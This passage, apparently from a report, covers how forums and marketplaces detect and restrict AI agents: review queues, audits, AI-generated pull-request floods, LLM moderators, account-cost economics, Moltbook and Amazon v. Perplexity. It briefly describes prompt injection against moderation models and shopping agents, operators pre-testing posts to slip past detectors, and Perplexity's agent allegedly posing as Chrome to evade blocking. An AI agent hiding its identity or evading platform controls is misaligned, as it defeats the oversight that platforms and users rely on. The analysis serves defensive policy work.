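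Suppose the forum puts all suspicious accounts in one queue and sets β to 20, and let *r* × ℓ be the expected loss from the best automatic decision. An account with a *p* of 0.5 has an expected loss of 0.5, so it goes to a moderator if at most 10 cases are waiting. The limit is 18 cases for an account with a *p* of 0.9 and one case for an account with a *p* of 0.05. If 15 cases are waiting, only the account at 0.9 gets a review. The account at 0.5 would also get one if it came up an hour later, when the queue had dropped to 10 cases or fewer.

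#### Guarantees and simulations

Lykouris and Weng judge a policy by its average regret, which is the extra harm per period compared with an idealised benchmark that has the same review capacity but immediately reviews every case it accepts.

They first show how badly two simple policies can do. One post arrives in every period, and the single reviewer finishes a review in half of the periods on average, so the benchmark reviews half of the posts. A policy that leaves everything to the software reviews none of them, and its regret is at least half the harm that an unreviewed post causes over its lifetime. A policy that sends every post to the reviewer creates a queue that grows forever, like the forum's with the loose threshold, and most posts are out of circulation before anyone looks at them. Its regret is at least a sixth of that harm.

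Under both simple policies, regret grows in proportion to the lifetime of a post, while BACID's regret grows at most with the square root of the lifetime. If posts stayed in circulation 100 times as long, the regret of the simple policies could grow 100-fold and BACID's bound only tenfold. Lykouris and Weng also prove that in some settings no deterministic policy can improve on the square root. These results describe how fast regret grows in the worst case, so they can't be used to predict how much harm a forum would avoid next month.

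The simulations covered a more varied situation, in which two types of post arrived at a steady rate over 500,000 periods while the number of reviewers switched between nine and two. Nine could review only three-quarters of the posts that arrived, and two only a sixth. Lykouris and Weng compared BACID with five policies that ignored the queue, including one that adjusted to the current number of arrivals and reviewers. BACID's regret stayed close to zero. The other five had much higher regret, which generally grew in proportion to the lifetime of a post.

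This is good evidence that a platform should check its review queue before adding to it. It is weaker evidence for BACID itself, because the simulated posts were artificial and the software was given the average harm of each type in advance. The model also assumes that reviewers are always right. It covers posts instead of accounts, and it leaves out operators who try to exploit the rule.

### What the software doesn't learn

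Many platforms use moderators' decisions to train their software. The software then chooses which cases moderators see, so it gets no correction on the cases it decides alone. This is the selective labels problem, which Lykouris and Weng call selective sampling.

On the forum, the software may give a low score to a new kind of agent that posts slowly and writes well. No moderator reviews the agent, so the next version of the software is trained without any new data about it and also gives it a low score. The same can happen with high scores. If the software restricts every account above 0.97 without review and one group of people regularly scores that high, the training data will never show that those restrictions were wrong. Appeals provide some corrections, but only from people who know about the restriction and complain.

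Lykouris and Weng give an example in which this problem makes a version of BACID fail. This version has to learn how harmful each type of post is, and it is "optimistic": when it has little data about a type, it treats reviews of that type as valuable. Half of the text posts and 95% of the videos are harmful. Text posts arrive first and stay in circulation much longer, so their queue is always the longest. Reviewers work on the longest queue, so they never see a video, even in a simulation of 100,000 periods. With no data on videos, the software estimates that they are neither harmful nor harmless on average and keeps them all.

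The proposed remedy is a separate priority queue for learning. If the software hasn't yet determined whether a type of post is harmful on average, it puts one such post at the front of the line and adds another only after a reviewer has handled the first. With this change, the software identified videos as harmful early in the simulation.

This method works only for types that the software can already tell apart. If it can't tell the new agents from ordinary members, it will put them in a type it classifies with confidence and won't send them for review.

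#### Random audits

A random audit avoids this blind spot because the software doesn't choose which accounts moderators check. The forum randomly picks some accounts that the software left alone and some that it restricted automatically, and moderators review them as if they were ordinary cases. They shouldn't know whether the software restricted an account, since that might influence their decision.

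Auditing unflagged accounts is a slow way to find agents. With the strict threshold, 9,811 of the forum's 10,000 accounts have no flag, and 60 of those are agents. If moderators audit ten a day for a month, they can expect to find about two agents among those 300 accounts, with a 16% chance of finding none.

The forum can do better by auditing a larger share of the accounts where mistakes are more likely. Suppose it splits the 300 audits evenly between the 187 accounts that only the loose threshold would flag and the 9,624 accounts with lower scores. It should find about 32 agents in the first group, enough to estimate how many the strict threshold misses there. To estimate the total, the forum has to multiply the share of agents found in each group by the size of that group, then add the two numbers. Pooling the 300 results would make agents look far more common than they are.

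In the larger group, 150 audits will probably find no agents. By the 3/*n* rule, agents could then still make up as much as 2% of the group, about ten times their real share. To lower that limit to 0.2%, the moderators would have to audit 1,500 accounts without finding an agent, which would take all their time for more than a week. Audits can therefore reveal a large group of hidden agents quite quickly, but they can't rule out a small one.

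Audits also use up review time. If the forum sets aside ten of its 200 daily reviews for audits, 190 remain for 189 flagged cases, and the average time a case spends in the system rises from 0.09 days to a full day. Lykouris and Weng criticise such fixed reservations because they can't adapt to changes in the number of cases. A better plan is to draw the random sample in advance and have moderators work through it only when no flagged case is waiting. Moderators have about 11 spare reviews a day, so ten audits would just fit, but they would leave almost no slack, and on a volunteer forum some moderators might leave.

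### Floods from outside

Large amounts of AI-generated material can overload reviewers even if they reject nearly all of it. The best recent evidence comes from open-source software, where anyone can propose a change to a project's code through a "pull request", and its maintainers, often volunteers, decide whether to accept it. Most of the AI-generated material probably comes from people using AI tools, but some comes from agents that submit on their own, and studies usually can't separate the two.

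Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular projects on the code-hosting site GitHub for pull requests whose title or label included a term such as "slop" or "AI spam". They found 1,786 after removing mistaken matches. The monthly number rose from 62 in January 2026 to a peak of 342 in May, and was 335 in July. Some of the rise may come from maintainers adopting the label, and the count leaves out pull requests that projects close without labelling them.

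Only 76 of the 10,000 projects had any labelled requests, and two of them received 42% of the total. Maintainers usually closed the requests within three days and rarely accepted any. Authors disclosed using AI in 14% of cases, and 1% did so only after a maintainer asked. Most maintainers gave no reason for closing or labelling a request, which saves time but gives honest contributors nothing to learn from. When maintainers did give reasons, some were concrete, such as code that failed to build, and others were hunches that the work looked AI-generated.

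*AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examines more than 2 million pull requests and issues (reports of bugs and other problems) from 294 projects, using the trend before 2025 to forecast what would have happened without the spread of AI tools. The number of pull requests rose, and the share that projects accepted fell. For people who contributed only once, the acceptance rate was 18% below the forecast. Because the method attributes every change in 2025 to AI, its estimates may include the effects of other causes, such as a difficult job market that led more people to pad their CVs.

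The best-known case is the bug bounty of curl, a widely used program for transferring data. For six years the project paid people who reported security flaws. According to Afroz and colleagues, about one report in six used to be valid, but the share fell to one in 20 or 30 after AI-generated reports arrived. Maintainers had to read three to five times as many reports to find one real flaw, and they ended the programme in January 2026.

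The queue formula assumes that moderators review each case with the same care no matter how many are waiting, but people under pressure review less carefully. In interviews for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers described shallow or missed reviews as AI increased the size and number of code changes. One said that people "want an approval, they don't want a review". A forum that tracks only its backlog could mistake hasty decisions for efficiency, so it should also check a sample of the decisions.

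An operator could also cause an overload deliberately. With the strict threshold, the forum can absorb only 11 extra cases a day. If an operator registers 12 decoy accounts a day that trip the detector, the backlog grows, and the operator's better-hidden accounts wait in it undisturbed. The upper threshold gives some protection because the software restricts very obvious decoys by itself. The operator therefore has to make decoys that look only moderately suspicious. BACID would limit the length of the queue, but its reviewers work on the type with the most cases waiting, so a steady supply of one type could keep them away from the others, as the text posts did in the video example.

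#### Limiting what reaches reviewers

GitHub has given maintainers several ways to reduce the number of cases that reach them. *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (GitHub, 2026) described temporary limits on what certain users can do in a project. In February, GitHub added settings that let a project turn off pull requests or accept them only from approved collaborators, according to Danjou in *GitHub Is Thinking About Killing Pull Requests*. In June, it let projects cap the number of pull requests an outside contributor can have open at once, according to *GitHub gives maintainers a throttle for the AI pull request surge* (Kravets, 2026), written for CodeRabbit, a company that sells AI code review.

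A cap per contributor would probably help only a little. Raskin and colleagues found 1,074 authors behind their 1,786 labelled requests, and more than half of those authors had only one. A cap would limit the author who opened 52, but it wouldn't affect those who submit once. On the forum, it would also do little against an operator who spreads activity over many accounts.

Closing a project to outsiders works better, but it also shuts out people the project needs. Afroz and colleagues call this a sustainability trap, in which projects choose defences that take little effort and then have trouble recruiting future maintainers. A blanket ban on AI would also block useful reports. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) reported that an agent from the security company Aisle had found three flaws in OpenSSL, software that protects much of the internet's traffic.

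Some projects instead try to shift review work back to contributors. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes policies that permit AI help but make a human contributor responsible for understanding, checking and disclosing the work. A forum could likewise ask operators to check their agents' posts before submitting them. Honest operators would probably comply, but careless or hostile ones could falsely claim they had.

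The forum can also treat related accounts as a single case. If 40 accounts recommend the same water filter, a moderator can examine the pattern once instead of reading 40 histories. A mistake would then affect up to 40 people, so the case deserves a longer review than a single account.

### Language models as reviewers

Platforms can also use language models to reduce the work left for human reviewers. The most prominent example on a forum is Reddit's Rules Hub, which judges posts by the intent of a rule. Its predecessor, Automod, mostly looks for words and patterns that moderators specify. Reddit's CEO, Steve Huffman, called Automod "hard to learn, hard to maintain", according to IBTimes UK's *Reddit Unveils AI-Powered Moderation Tools To Help Enforce Rules*.

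Reddit's Rules Hub can flag, filter or remove a suspected violation. Moderators can test a rule on old posts before turning it on and read logs that explain each action, Android Authority reported in August. Over 700 communities had tested Rules Hub by then. Reddit was offering it to new communities and planned a wider release later in 2026, but said it wasn't ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated communities.

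The tool saves time if it closes cases without a person or makes each review faster. If it only adds posts to the queue, it creates work unless it replaces less accurate flags. If a model correctly closed 50 of the forum's 189 daily cases, the mean time a case spends in the system would fall from about two hours to 24 minutes. A model that shortened each review by a fifth would have the same effect, because either change would leave room for 61 more reviews a day instead of 11.

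Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026) argue for this kind of help in *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, a survey whose lead author works at Google. They describe models that summarise long comment threads for a reviewer and draft explanations that refer to the platform's policy. On the forum, a model could list every comment in the water-filter account's history that names the brand, with times and links. The moderator could check the list in a minute and would still make the decision.

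The survey also cites evidence that a model's errors depend on how its developer trained it. Some models consistently missed abusive messages, and others consistently flagged harmless ones, probably because their training had made them cautious. As with Bot-Mod, a forum would have to retest after changing models.

In *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) argue against relying on such tools because a written instruction doesn't guarantee how a model will behave. One reason is that the model developer's own instructions rank above the moderators'. A post can also contain text that tries to manipulate the model (prompt injection), which is an especially serious problem for a forum that wants to restrict AI agents. As with Bot-Mod, an agent's operator could also test drafts on a similar model and post only those that pass.

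Their other objections concern the community. Volunteers learn what a rule means by discussing difficult cases, and they lose that knowledge if a model decides those cases. They may also start writing rules the model can follow instead of the rules they want. Neumann and colleagues conclude that models should only assist people, because a model can't take responsibility for a decision. The paper offers arguments rather than experimental results, so it doesn't show how often these problems occur or whether they are worse than a four-week backlog.

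There is little independent evidence on how well Rules Hub works. In *Reddit mods*, a newsletter, Scott quoted a moderator who said it could enforce only two of their community's eight rules. Scott also quoted a Reddit vice-president, who conceded it was "not even close" to replacing Automod. One moderator's experience may not be typical, but the concession fits Reddit's caution about large communities. According to The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026), Reddit has promised to leave existing enforcement in place until moderators have helped test the replacements.

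Keeping a person in charge helps only if that person sometimes disagrees with the model. The Next Web cites Wharton School research that found people accept AI outputs 80% of the time. That may be reasonable if the outputs are usually right. The forum can check whether moderators catch the model's mistakes by occasionally giving them a case with a known answer and a wrong recommendation, and counting how often they notice.

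If the forum lets a model close cases without a moderator, it should start with the harmless ones. Under the two-threshold rule with a review cost of 0.3, the model can clear an account that is 25% likely to be an agent, but a moderator should review one that is 95% likely to be an agent.

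## Restricting the post, the account or the operator

A forum has several options between ignoring a suspicious account and banning it. The table lists them roughly from mildest to most severe, although the order depends on who is affected. For example, a company whose product runs on the forum's API would probably rather lose its posting rights than its API key.

| Restriction | What it stops | Cost to a wrongly restricted user | Undoing it | Moderator time |
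|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label as automated | Hidden automation | Readers distrust or skip the user's posts | Instant | Saves little |
| Rate limit | High volume | Slow replies in busy threads | Instant, or it expires | Saves a lot |
| Hold for approval | Bad posts reaching readers | Posts appear late or never | Easy, but the thread may be over | Adds a decision for every post |
| Reduced visibility | Most of the account's reach | Few readers and replies | Easy, but past readers don't return | Saves a lot |
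| Read-only access | Posting, voting and messaging | The user can't take part but keeps the account | Easy | Saves a lot until the user complains |
| Key revocation | All use of the API | Every tool that uses the key breaks | Needs a new key and some repair work | Saves time unless the agent moves to the website |
| Account ban | Everything the account does | Loss of name, history and contacts | Possible if the forum kept the data, but some people won't come back | Saves time until the operator registers again |
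| Operator ban | Every account the forum can link to the operator | Loss of all accounts, and harm to any customers | Slow, because many accounts and tools depend on it | Saves the most, but needs the most careful review |

Labelling an account as automated only addresses the objection that it hides its automation. If the forum labelled the water-filter account, the advertising would continue. A rate limit works whether a person or a program runs the account, so misjudging which one it is does less harm. Reduced visibility does more harm when users aren't told about it and keep writing posts that nobody sees.

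Holding posts for approval uses up scarce moderator time. If each of the 189 accounts on the strict list writes three comments a day, moderators get 567 comments to review for each day of the hold, but they have time for only 200 reviews. Moltbook, the social network for agents, avoids this by automating the hold. According to ClawHub's *moltbook*, a copy of the site's instructions to agents, a new post can stay hidden until the agent solves a garbled arithmetic problem, usually within five minutes. Moltbook suspends an account after ten failures in a row. The test stops simple scripts but lets AI agents through, so it doesn't suit a forum for people.

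Revoking a key can be mild or severe, depending on whether the forum issues a new one. TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook* reported that the site reset all its keys after a security breach exposed them. Agents kept their names and histories and needed only a new key. If a forum refuses to issue a new key, the agent may move to the ordinary website, where the forum can no longer recognise it by its key.

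### Acting before the review

The cost rule for thresholds changes when the restriction is mild. Let *s* be the share of an agent's harm that a limit prevents, and C_limit the harm it does to a person or permitted agent who shouldn't have received it. The limit is worth imposing when

p > C_limit / (C_limit + s × C_miss)

Suppose a missed agent does 1 unit of harm, and a cap of two comments a day prevents 80% of it but does 0.1 units of harm to a person limited by mistake. The threshold for applying the cap is then 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.8), or about 0.11. The threshold was 0.9 for a ban that does 9 units of harm to a wrongly banned person. The next table gives the total harm if the forum acts on a whole list without reviewing anyone.

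| Measure | Restrict nobody | Strict list | Loose list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 200 | 501 | 1,784 |
| Cap of two comments a day | 200 | 93 | 76 |

Bans do more harm on the loose list and the cap does less, so the forum should use the loose list for mild limits and a stricter one for bans. Only 21% of the extra accounts on the loose list are agents, which is too few to justify a moderator's time but enough to justify a cap.

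The result depends on *s*. The cap doesn't affect a slow agent that posts once a day, and if most agents were like that, *s* might be 10%. The threshold would then rise to 0.5, and capping the loose list would do slightly more harm than restricting no one. For slow agents, reduced visibility or a hold is more useful, but it does more harm to people restricted by mistake.

A temporary limit can also last too long if it stays in place until a moderator reviews the case. With the loose threshold, a new case can wait about 26 days, which is a long time for an innocent member to be held to two posts a day. The forum could let the limit expire after three days unless a moderator confirms it or new signals appear. A patient operator would wait it out, but would lose three days of normal posting each time. The software must also lift the limit once a moderator clears the member. Discord's software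 failed to lift bans after reviewers had cleared the users.

### Bans when accounts are nearly free

Banning an account sets its operator back only as much as replacing it does. On Moltbook in early 2026, replacing an account took almost no effort or money. Wiz, the security company that found Moltbook's exposed database, reported in *Hacking Moltbook* that the platform had 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. Anyone could register millions of agents with a simple loop, because Moltbook did not limit the rate of registration. According to NDTV, Wiz researcher Nagli wrote on 31 January that his own agent had just registered 500,000 accounts.

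If the total includes those 500,000, a third of it came from one researcher's test, so the average of 88 is a poor guide to the typical owner. Many agents may have had no owner, because an agent received its key as soon as it registered and a person could claim it later by posting a message on X. TechRadar noted that two studies had found far fewer active agents than registered ones.

ClawHub's *Moltbook*, an earlier copy of Moltbook's instructions, contains the rule "One bot per X account" and a limit of 50 comments a day. But Moltbook counted comments per key, and each agent had its own key, so an operator with 88 agents could post 4,400 comments a day without breaking the limit. The limit also can't have worked at first, because the four coordinated accounts that Li found far exceeded it.

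If an operator did the same to the hypothetical forum, moderators doing 200 reviews a day would need nearly seven years to check 500,000 accounts one at a time. The operator could replace the accounts within hours.

Quick bans can still make spam more expensive. Phone-verified Google accounts once sold for as little as 8.5 cents each. If such an account posts 50 comments a day during the 26 days its case waits for review, each comment costs the operator less than a hundredth of a cent. If a moderator bans the account within about two hours, as with the strict threshold, it posts only about four comments, at roughly two cents each. Capping the account at two comments a day once it is flagged raises the cost per comment 25-fold over the same 26 days, before anyone has looked at the account.

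### Limits per operator

A limit per operator counts all the operator's accounts together, so registering more accounts doesn't raise it. However, it is hard to know which accounts belong to the same operator. Forums usually rely on something that operators have to obtain, such as a phone number or an internet address, and one of these can often serve several accounts.

Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, worked out how much operators save this way. If a resource costs *K* and supports *m* accounts, and each account has a further cost *c* that can't be shared, then:

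- an account with its own resource costs K + c
- an account that shares a fully used resource costs K/m + c

They applied a version of this model to prices from a study of Google accounts in 2013 and 2014. A person who wanted one account could buy one verification code for 14 cents. An operator could buy a SIM card for 42 cents and use it for five accounts. Each account also needed an email address and a solved CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop programs, which together cost 0.57 cents. The person therefore paid 14.57 cents, and the operator paid just under 9 cents per account. The table shows how various defences change these costs when the operator wants 60 accounts and always picks the cheapest way to get them.

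| Defence | Extra cost to the operator (60 accounts) | Extra cost to a person (one account) |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the cost of every account by 1 cent | $0.60 | $0.01 |
| Raise the price of a single code by 1 cent | $0 | $0.01 |
| Raise the price of a SIM card by 1 cent | $0.12 | $0 |
| Allow at most four accounts per number | $1.26 | $0 |
| Allow at most three accounts per number | $3.36 | $0 |

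Raising the price of verification codes hurts only honest newcomers, because the operator doesn't buy the codes. A cap of three accounts per phone number eliminates all of the operator's savings and doesn't affect a person with one account. But when a SIM card costs 14 cents, the cap has to be one account per number, so a parent and child who share a phone can't both join. Maleki and colleagues leave such people out of their calculation.

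The prices are old, and five accounts per card is only a lower bound on the reuse the Google study observed, but the model is still useful for a rough sense of scale. At 14.57 cents each, Nagli's 500,000 accounts would have cost about $73,000. That would deter most pranksters, but a well-funded campaign that needs only 60 accounts would pay less than nine dollars.

#### People who share a connection

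Limits per internet address are the easiest to set up and the most likely to restrict the wrong people. IPv4 addresses, the older type, are in short supply, so many mobile and home internet providers put large numbers of customers behind one. A single address can represent hundreds or thousands of users (Giotsas and Fayed, *One IP address, many users*). Hsu, Pearce and colleagues (2026) studied the logs of a company that delivers web content worldwide in *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses*. They found that less than 2% of active IPv4 addresses produced over 40% of the traffic because so many people shared them, and that this share of traffic was rising.

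If a mobile provider puts 1,000 customers behind one address and 1% of them want to join the forum, a cap of five accounts per address turns away five of the ten. Slides from the Multi-Service Networking Workshop (2025) report that rate limits were three times as likely to hit addresses shared by a provider's customers as other addresses, although traffic from the shared addresses looked no more automated. Africa and Central and South-East Asia had the highest proportions of shared addresses. The forum could set a higher cap for addresses it knows to be shared, but a small site has few ways to identify them. Hsu and colleagues mention a proposal from May 2026 for networks to report their own shared addresses, but don't know how widely it will be adopted.

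The weaker the evidence that accounts belong together, the milder the joint restriction should be. If the forum mistakes the 30 office workers who joined during a gardening talk for one operator, a joint limit of 50 comments a day would barely affect them, while an operator ban would remove all 30. A breach like Moltbook's adds another risk, because anyone with the exposed keys could post as someone else's agent. After Meta bought Moltbook in March, new terms made people solely responsible for everything their agents do, according to Financial Express' *How Meta’s new terms of service for Moltbook*. Even with such a term, the platform has to establish that a person's agent did the posting before holding that person responsible.

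#### Deposits

A forum can make losing an account expensive by requiring a deposit that it keeps after a violation. In the earlier comparison, a declared agent could post 300 comments a month and a hidden one 1,500. If the forum catches half the hidden agents before they post anything, declaring is better for the operator when being caught would lose it more than the value of 900 comments. If the operator values a comment at one cent, a deposit of just over nine euros would be enough.

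The forum can't tell hidden agents from people at sign-up, so it would have to ask every newcomer for a nine-euro deposit. Many would go elsewhere, including people without a bank card. A wrongful ban would also take the member's money, which raises C_wrong and so the certainty the forum needs before banning anyone. If it charged only declared agents, their operators would have one more reason to hide them. Deposits therefore suit marketplaces and paid APIs, whose users expect to pay, much better than an open forum. Maleki and colleagues cite a similar older finding that an email charge high enough to deter spammers would also burden legitimate senders.

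#### Waiting periods

Moltbook later added stricter limits for new agents. In their first 24 hours, they can post once every two hours instead of every 30 minutes and write 20 comments instead of 50. These limits slow down an operator who uses accounts as soon as they are registered, but an operator who registers 1,000 accounts at once can wait out the limits on all of them in one day. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a proposal for knowledge bases that agents maintain together, acknowledges that its own waiting period is a weak barrier to patient adversaries, since new agent identities cost almost nothing.

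A person who joins because her dog has eaten something poisonous needs an answer that evening. A partial limit on posting serves her much better than a complete block, because she only needs to post one question.

*Deliberative Curation* also recommends limiting how fast anyone can create identities. If the limit applies to the whole forum, an attacker can use it to shut out newcomers. For example, if a forum allowed 100 new accounts a day and each day received 50 requests from people and 10,000 from one operator, a random draw would admit about one person every two days.

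#### Earned trust

The forum can also loosen an account's limits as its record improves. Running many accounts doesn't reduce the effort per account, as it does with a waiting period, because each account has to make its own contributions. This approach also helps people behind a shared address, since their standing depends on what they post. Its drawback is that newcomers start slowly.

If other accounts judge the contributions, though, an operator can have its accounts praise each other. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined a public registry in which AI agents collect feedback from those they have dealt with. On one of the blockchains that host the registry, the study flagged 92.6% of the feedback as coming from fake identities. Feedback with a claimed proof of payment was no more reliable, because the registry didn't check the proofs. The forum should therefore count only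 approval from moderators or long-standing members, which takes some of their time.

Trusted accounts are also more valuable to steal or buy. The keys exposed on Moltbook included those of its best-known agents, and Reddit moderators already face accounts that have been "warmed up" with ordinary-looking histories. So platforms should give trusted accounts higher limits but not exempt them from limits altogether.

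A bad record is harder to keep attached to an operator than a good one, because the operator can abandon it along with the account. *Trust Without Trusting* (2026) proposes carrying over an operator's violations when the operator registers an agent again, but its safeguards haven't been tested under attack. The proposal also requires that operators can't easily replace their identities. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests allowing each person at most one basic credential and tying all of that person's agents to it, but acknowledges that the usual ways of checking this don't scale easily.

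### Closing a channel to everyone

A platform that can't single out the accounts or operators it objects to can close the route they use. Reddit was due to do this on 13 November 2026 by ending support for RSS, a format that lets feed readers and other programs fetch a site's newest posts. *Reddit RSS feeds shut down on 13 November over AI scraping* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Reddit's announcement blamed large-scale scraping (automated copying) and abuse, offered moderators a tool that sends alerts to Discord, and told everyone else that "there is no replacement".

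The closure took a tool away from the people who review posts. In *Reddit is ending RSS support*, Downes (2026) notes that moderators often use RSS to read new posts within their own workflow. One moderator told Reddit that it was the only way they found out about posts in some communities. In *Reddit to Remove RSS*, Tsai (2026) quotes Jeff Johnson, a software developer who followed Reddit by RSS and planned to leave and close the community where he supported his product's users. Reddit had begun to limit the rate of RSS requests in June, and Johnson asked why it hadn't simply tightened the limits.

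One answer is that a scraper can spread its requests over many addresses, as spammers spread comments over many accounts. Another is that scraping wasn't the only motive. Reddit is moving towards requiring a login for most of the site, and Downes (2026) wrote in *Reddit Blamed Scrapers for Killing RSS* that logged-in users see better-targeted advertising and bring in over 80% of its revenue. Huffman openly gave advertising as a reason for the login requirement, along with user experience, safety regulation and protecting data. He also wrote that most unauthorised access happens through logged-out pages, according to Blaze Media's *Reddit locks down as bots eat the internet. Can online anonymity survive?* (2026). These motives are compatible, but a platform that profits from closing a channel has less reason to look for a milder measure.

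Marketplace's *Reddit pivots to a login-only experience* (2026) reported that Gilbert, the researcher who moderates r/AskHistorians, expects the login requirement to discourage future contributions. Reddit was less strict with Old Reddit, the site's classic design. Moderators and anyone who had used it in the previous six months keep their access, so the restriction affects people who arrive later or come back after a long absence.

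Reddit could also have tied each RSS feed to a logged-in account and cut off accounts that fetched too much. Feed readers would have kept working for most people, and each mistake would have affected only one user. Scrapers would have responded by registering more accounts, so the restriction would have worked only as well as Reddit limited account creation.

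## Agents acting for customers on marketplaces and through APIs

Operators set up most of the accounts described so far for programs to use. A shopping agent, however, usually works inside an account that a customer opened years ago, with her own name, address, bank card and order history. The marketplace may object to the agent even though the account is genuine and its owner asked the agent to buy something.

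When an agent acts through a customer's account, the account is a poor target for a restriction. Banning it punishes a paying customer, and she can't clear herself by proving she is human, because the platform already accepts that she is. Amazon at first suspended the accounts of customers who used an outside shopping agent, then reversed course, according to IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*. Since then it has tried to stop the agents and the companies that make them.

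### What marketplaces lose and shoppers gain

Marketplaces earn money from advertising products as well as selling them. Amazon took in about $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban*. An agent that picks a kettle by price and rating may skip the sponsored listings, but this puts at risk only the part of that revenue that comes from shoppers who use agents.

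The security objection is that the agent sees what the customer sees, including her orders and account pages. PPC Land's *Why Amazon's $69 billion ad business hangs on a browser lawsuit* reports that Perplexity, which Amazon sued over its agent, says its software sends encrypted screenshots or page copies to its servers and deletes the screenshots within 30 days. So both sides agree that some account information leaves the customer's computer, but disagree about how much that matters. A dishonest seller could also hide instructions to the agent in a product description, and the customer might not notice until the parcel arrived.

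Agents also weaken the signals that marketplaces use to catch fraud. Suppose a marketplace takes 10,000 orders a day, 20 of them from thieves using stolen accounts. Its software flags orders placed without normal typing or mouse movement, including 10 of the thieves' orders and 50 from honest customers. About 17% of flagged orders are therefore fraudulent. That is above the 10% threshold worked out earlier for blocking a payment, so it makes sense to block them.

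If 5% of the honest customers start using agents, the software will flag about 546 honest orders and the same 10 fraudulent ones. Fewer than 2% of the flagged orders will be fraudulent, and blocking them will do more harm than good. The flag will no longer be a useful sign of fraud, even though the new agents are all honest.

Shoppers who use agents save time and see fewer advertisements. They can also compare products by their own criteria, and people who struggle to use a crowded shop page with a screen reader can describe what they want instead. Agent makers can offer a product that works on the sites people already use without negotiating with each one. Perplexity told the court that agents have no "eyeballs" for Amazon's advertising, which appeals to shoppers but hurts Amazon.

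Amazon's claim that agents serve shoppers badly is weaker. Amazon argues that agents bypass its personalised pages and so suggest products without considering a customer's history. Some customers may miss the personalised suggestions, but they can stop using the agent.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon traces the dispute to November 2024. According to the complaint, as reported by Retail Insight Network, Perplexity's Buy with Pro feature was then placing orders through Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. Comet, Perplexity's web browser, works in the shopper's own account instead. Its optional agent, the Assistant, can search for products, compare them and place an order.

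Amazon says it first detected Comet in its store in August 2025. It told Perplexity to stop and tried to block the agent. A site can easily block a program that gives its name in the user-agent header, but according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a name that would have let Amazon recognise the agent. Amazon alleges that Comet falsely identified itself as Google Chrome and that Perplexity released new versions to avoid detection.

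Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* points out that browsers, privacy tools and testing software often leave out identifying names. So a missing name is generally poor evidence of bad intent. But Perplexity knew that Amazon objected and would have blocked it if it had given a name.

#### The suit and the injunction

Amazon sued on 4 November 2025 in the federal court for northern California under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. The CFAA forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, and a company can sue if violations cost it at least $5,000 in a year.

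On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. It barred Perplexity from using AI agents in Amazon's protected systems or giving others the means to do so. Chesney found that Amazon was likely to win because it had not authorised the access, regardless of what its customers had permitted.

At the hearing, Judge Chesney said that people should be able to bring shopping assistants with them, but felt "kind of stuck" with so broad a statute, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back*.

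The order was due to take effect on 17 March, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, put it on hold that day while it considered Perplexity's appeal. The ban never took effect (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026, *Who's Really at the Keyboard*).

#### The appeal

The Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction on 4 August 2026, in an opinion by Judge Milan Smith. The result turned on who "accesses" Amazon's computers when a shopper uses the Assistant. The judges reasoned as follows:

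1. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, which means a person or a company. The Assistant is a tool, so it can't break this law itself.
2. Perplexity could still be liable if it used the tool to enter Amazon's computers. The Supreme Court has defined access as entering a computer system or a part of one.
3. Comet runs on the shopper's computer. The browser requests a page from Amazon, the Assistant sends a screenshot to Perplexity's servers, and the servers send back instructions about what to do on the page. Perplexity's servers never connect to Amazon's.
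4. The shopper is therefore the one who accesses Amazon, with the Assistant's help. Receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not amount to entry by Perplexity.

The judges also urged caution because the CFAA is a criminal law too, and Amazon's reading could have exposed ordinary shoppers to prosecution for helping Perplexity gain access. The claim under California law failed for the same reason as the federal one. California's law defines access more broadly, but it too applies only to the person who accesses a computer or causes the access.

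The Ninth Circuit had reached the opposite result in an older case. Power Ventures ran a service that combined people's social media accounts, and the court held it liable for continuing to access Facebook after Facebook objected, although users had agreed to the service. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* explains that the judges distinguished the two cases because Power Ventures' own systems caused messages to go out on Facebook without first passing through a user's machine.

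Amazon had also argued that it would suffer harm that money couldn't repair, partly because the Assistant might not choose the best product or price. The judges found this evidence weak and abstract, and Amazon's security concerns unconvincing.

#### How far the decision reaches

The judges were ruling on a preliminary injunction, so they assessed only whether Amazon was likely to win on the evidence so far. They did not have to decide whether a customer's permission can override a marketplace's refusal, because in their view Perplexity had not accessed the site and so its authorisation did not matter.

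They also limited their decision to the facts before them. An agent maker with more control over its agent, or one whose servers connect directly to the shop, might count as the one entering. According to JOLT Digest, a publication of Harvard's law and technology journal, agents are increasingly moving from users' computers to their makers' servers. Two agents could then make the same purchase for the same customer but carry different legal risks depending on where they run. Shoppers would have no obvious way to tell which kind they were using.

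The law firm Wilson Sonsini lists several other claims that remain open: interference with contracts, trespass to property (in this case Amazon's servers) and bypassing copyright protections. Contract is the most direct route, because the judges wrote in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users.

#### Since August

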